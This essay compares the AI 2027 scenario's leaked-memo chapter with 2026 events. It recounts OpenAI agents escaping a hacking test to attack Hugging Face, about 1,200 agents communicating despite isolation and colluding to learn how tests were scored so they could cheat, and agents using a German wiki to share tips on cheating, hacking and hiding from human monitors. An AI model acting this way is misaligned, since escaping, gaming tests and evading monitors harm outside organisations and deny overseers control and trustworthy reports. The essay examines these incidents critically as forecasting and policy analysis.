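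Even if the first superhuman coder arrived on schedule in March 2027, Agent-4 could be late. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the progress they describe in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. In the story, Agent-4 comes six months after the superhuman coder. At a fifth of the speed, it would take 30 months and arrive in September 2029.

Halving the chance that a system like Agent-4 exists by October 2027 roughly halves the chance of the whole sequence leading to a leak that month. A delay of a year or two in Agent-4's arrival has much less effect on the probability of the looser forecast, because its deadline is the end of 2030.

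A leaked memo does not require an AI as capable as Agent-4, though. Researchers could find evidence that a weaker secret system was working against them, and someone could leak that evidence in October 2027. This would match the most important part of the forecast even if AI research was running at only two or three times its normal speed. The argument for carrying on would be weaker, because a month's pause would lose two or three months of ordinary progress instead of four years.

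The chapter would also probably play out differently if it took place 18 months later. The leak would come in April 2029, after a presidential election, and a new administration would be deciding how to respond. Congress might have passed a whistleblower law by then, or given the government power to block models. The public would have had another year and a half to get used to AIs that misbehave, which in Harms's view would make people harder to alarm.

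## What happened in 2026, set against the forecast

On 29 September 2026, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to raise concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest AI models during tests. The reporters, Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, had seen the emails. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the article, executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no safeguards. Months later, its models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations.

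This is the closest event so far to the leak in AI 2027, and it involves the same newspaper. It came too early to count, because the window for scoring the forecast opens in April 2027. It also differs from the fictional leak in what the insiders knew and what the public had already heard.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, some OpenAI models escaped during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted several days. According to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, it was the first known case of a company losing control of its AIs so badly that their actions would have been a serious felony if a human had done the same.

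OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had communicated with each other, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. Its main purpose seems to have been to find out how the test would score the agents, which would help them cheat.

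Agent-4 has longer-term aims, such as gaining influence and shaping its successor, whereas the July agents were trying to score well. In the AI 2027 team's forecast of AI goals, that is closest to "scoring well in training", which Kokotajlo considered far more likely than Larsen did. But Ajeya Cotra, whom Platformer identifies as one of the METR investigators, was surprised that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others. A selfish interest in scoring well doesn't explain this cooperation, and Agent-4's copies also work together.

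The investigators could study motives because the agents wrote to each other in odd but readable English. Agent-4's neuralese would have given them much less evidence. Readable reasoning may not last, though. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI tested a newer model, Astra, and found that its written reasoning could reveal substantially less about misbehaviour.

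The investigation was also narrow. OpenAI gave the researchers a few days on site, limited their review to roughly the week of the attack, and excluded a separate compromise of its own systems. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. The finding about motive therefore covers only the agents the researchers could study, and others may have behaved differently.

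In an essay that August, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one. She put it more than halfway between the simple cheating of six months earlier and a full AI takeover. She also expected that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, the best agents would be able to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company. That is well before OpenBrain's researchers become suspicious of Agent-4 in AI 2027. These were her personal views, and a system that could do this might never try. OpenAI also called the attack a warning shot, but *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argued that little about the hack itself was new and that the interesting question was why this incident got so much attention.

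### How the emails differ from the memo

The two OpenAI employees complained that the company was not watching closely enough. They did not report that a model was working against it. In the forecast, OpenBrain's researchers have watched Agent-4 and found signs that it is scheming.

The public also knew about the attack before the Times report. OpenAI had disclosed it on 21 July in a blog post that Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, described as bombshell news under an innocuous title. In August OpenAI released a technical report, and Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. From the emails, readers also learned that employees had spoken up and that executives had put the schedule first. This was damaging to OpenAI, but it told readers little about the AI itself.

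One of the models in the attack was an internal system unknown to the public. OpenAI later said it was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. This is some evidence against Max Harms's view that companies would not keep their best systems secret. However, nobody has reported that the prototype was as capable as Agent-4, and OpenAI itself revealed its existence.

OpenAI itself also published evidence of misalignment, and such disclosures leave a whistleblower less to leak. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a section headed "An ecosystem of misalignment".

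OpenAI was less open about an earlier incident. For about two months, its agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits. Nolan reported that the agents shared tips for cheating on tests, hacking and hiding from human monitors. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and it described the incident as misalignment.

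| | Memo in AI 2027 | OpenAI emails | Wiki incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| What insiders knew | Signs that Agent-4 was scheming | Weak monitoring of tests | Agents were misusing an outside website |
| How the story came out | A leaked document | Reporters saw internal emails | Outside researchers found the edits, and employees talked to Reuters |
| Was the AI's misbehaviour already public? | No | Yes, for two months | No |
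| Was the AI working against its developer? | Probably | The emails did not address this | Yes, by cheating on its tests |

The wiki incident matches the forecast better than the emails do on secrecy and misalignment, but less well on documents. If someone had leaked an internal document about the wiki before anyone outside OpenAI noticed the edits, the leak would have closely resembled the forecast, though on a smaller scale and with a less capable system than Agent-4.

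### Employees who spoke up

AI 2027 describes a single whistleblower, but in 2026 many employees of AI companies raised concerns publicly. More than a thousand signed an open letter in July calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, according to WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries an NPR report.

The attack also contributed to the resignation of a researcher at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, who gave dire warnings about where the technology was heading. The resignation, which NPR covered in September, reportedly helped prompt the Senate's AI bill. The researcher's public warnings may therefore have had some of the same effects as the leaked memo in AI 2027.

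Some employees may also have lost their jobs for speaking up. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators. The three said that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns.

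It isn't clear from the public record who is right. Korbak said OpenAI gave its reasons only verbally and without details. Wang said OpenAI fired her over her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain pushes out safety sympathisers because it thinks they might talk. OpenAI denies doing anything similar, but the three warned that their dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues. Employees who fear for their jobs may say nothing, or may go to a reporter anonymously instead of to their managers.

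Anonymous sources have already had some influence. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has collected sixteen cases of insiders' disclosures, some from one person and some from more than 30. It links them to results including a police raid on xAI's French offices and a Senate investigation. In one case, OpenAI tried to find the source of a leak by having a special version of ChatGPT compare internal messages, emails and documents with published reports. It is therefore already realistic that an AI could help hunt for a whistleblower, as Agent-4 could in AI 2027 because it controls network security.

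### The model OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times article.

OpenBrain's leaders are more reluctant to pause Agent-4, but they also have more to lose. OpenAI's decision not to sell a model is also different from a decision to stop using it in-house, since a company could withhold a model from the public and still use it to do research. OpenAI's pause in training is a better parallel, although it did not keep new models off the market for long, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

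AI 2027 assumes that OpenBrain's leaders want conclusive evidence before they act. OpenAI's decision to shelve a release because of test results counts against that assumption. Researchers have less reason to write a desperate memo if their company acts on weaker evidence.

### Widespread worry, low priority

AI 2027 predicts that 20% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in October 2027. The nearest category in Gallup's poll is "Advancement of computers/technology". In October 2026, 1% of Americans named it, while 26% named the government.

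The category could overstate concern about AI by including complaints about other technology. It could also miss people who worry about losing their jobs to AI, because Gallup may count them under unemployment. Respondents may give more than one answer, so someone can name both AI and the government, which makes 20% somewhat easier to reach.

None of this is enough to explain a gap of 19 percentage points. The share would have to double about every 12 weeks to get from 1% to 20% in a year. In July 2026 the public learned that AI could hack autonomously, which Kokotajlo and colleagues expected to precede a rise to 4% in 2027. Three months later the share was still 1%. It has time to reach 4%, but it did not rise quickly after the Hugging Face attack.

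The public appears much more worried in other polling. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast. These results are compatible, because people can worry about AI and still consider other problems more important.

The public is already suspicious of AI, as AI 2027 forecast, but does not yet rank it among its top concerns. A leak would have to change people's priorities more than their opinions. The attack apparently did little to change those priorities. In July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the attack's implications, and 80,000 Hours still thinks it has had less attention than it deserves.

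*AI 2027* is about secrecy as much as danger, and an attack that the company discloses and explains may anger people less than a leak. Readers of the fictional article also learn that AI could take most white-collar jobs, which affects far more of them than a break-in at a company they have never heard of.

*AI 2027 vs. Reality*, a comparison written before the attack, rated alignment problems as 12 to 18 months ahead of the scenario, and the public and political response as more than 12 months behind it. It attributed the slow response partly to the lack of a major public incident. The attack was such an incident. Politicians responded faster than the Gallup figure would suggest.

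### Investigations and lawsuits

By early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security practices. In the scenario, the opposition party is especially eager to stop AI, but in 2026 officials from both the opposition and the president's own party raised concerns about AI companies.

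After the attack, two Democratic members of the House, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar incidents. Ryan said that the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki. European law requires companies to report serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models, usually within 15 days. AI 2027 predicted that America's allies would be furious at OpenBrain and the White House for withholding information from them, whereas in 2026 American politicians complained that OpenAI was telling Europe more than it told them.

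The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The forecast also includes subpoenas, but they come from Congress. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The emails could matter in such a case because they show that employees had foreseen trouble. The AI critic Gary Marcus had predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that the Times story would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit over the damage.

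The White House has been less consistent. In October, President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence. In November, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In AI 2027, a small group of officials meets in August 2027, two months before the leak, to plan how to respond to a rogue AI. They consider a rogue AI unlikely but agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for its data centres. If the real task force did similar work, the government would be better prepared for a leak than it was for the July attack.

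No American official is known to have joined the management of a leading AI company. In AI 2027, officials sit on an Oversight Committee inside OpenBrain that votes on what to do with Agent-4. Investigations and lawsuits put pressure on a company from outside but don't give officials a role in its management. A power to switch off dangerous models, the idea behind the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, would not give them one either.

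Trump's opposition to regulation is only weak evidence against this part of the forecast, because the fictional White House gains influence through a contract rather than regulation. A president who dislikes regulation could still want that kind of control.

### What the AI 2027 authors said

Daniel Kokotajlo commented on the attack in the Times article. According to a Chinese summary, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), he blamed OpenAI for poor security and for careless training that made its models prone to such behaviour, and said other AI companies were not much better. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and had slowed some of its AI development, but needed to improve faster.

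Kokotajlo's point about training is close to AI 2027's explanation of Agent-4's misalignment, but he was talking about the causes of the attack, not about whether a memo would leak in October 2027.

In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a collection of reactions, Scott Alexander objected to the word "magic" in arguments about what AI might do. He recalled that sceptics once said AI companies would need magic to get billions of dollars of computing power, and the companies then got it by ordinary means. This is a fair objection to dismissing a forecast because it sounds strange, but it gives no reason to believe the detailed sequence in the October chapter.

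The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the investigators' findings would have seemed "too on the nose" as fiction, partly because the people involved were so blind. That weakens a common objection to AI 2027, that a real company would never be so careless. The emails weaken it further, because OpenAI's staff had warned its executives, who still put the release date first.
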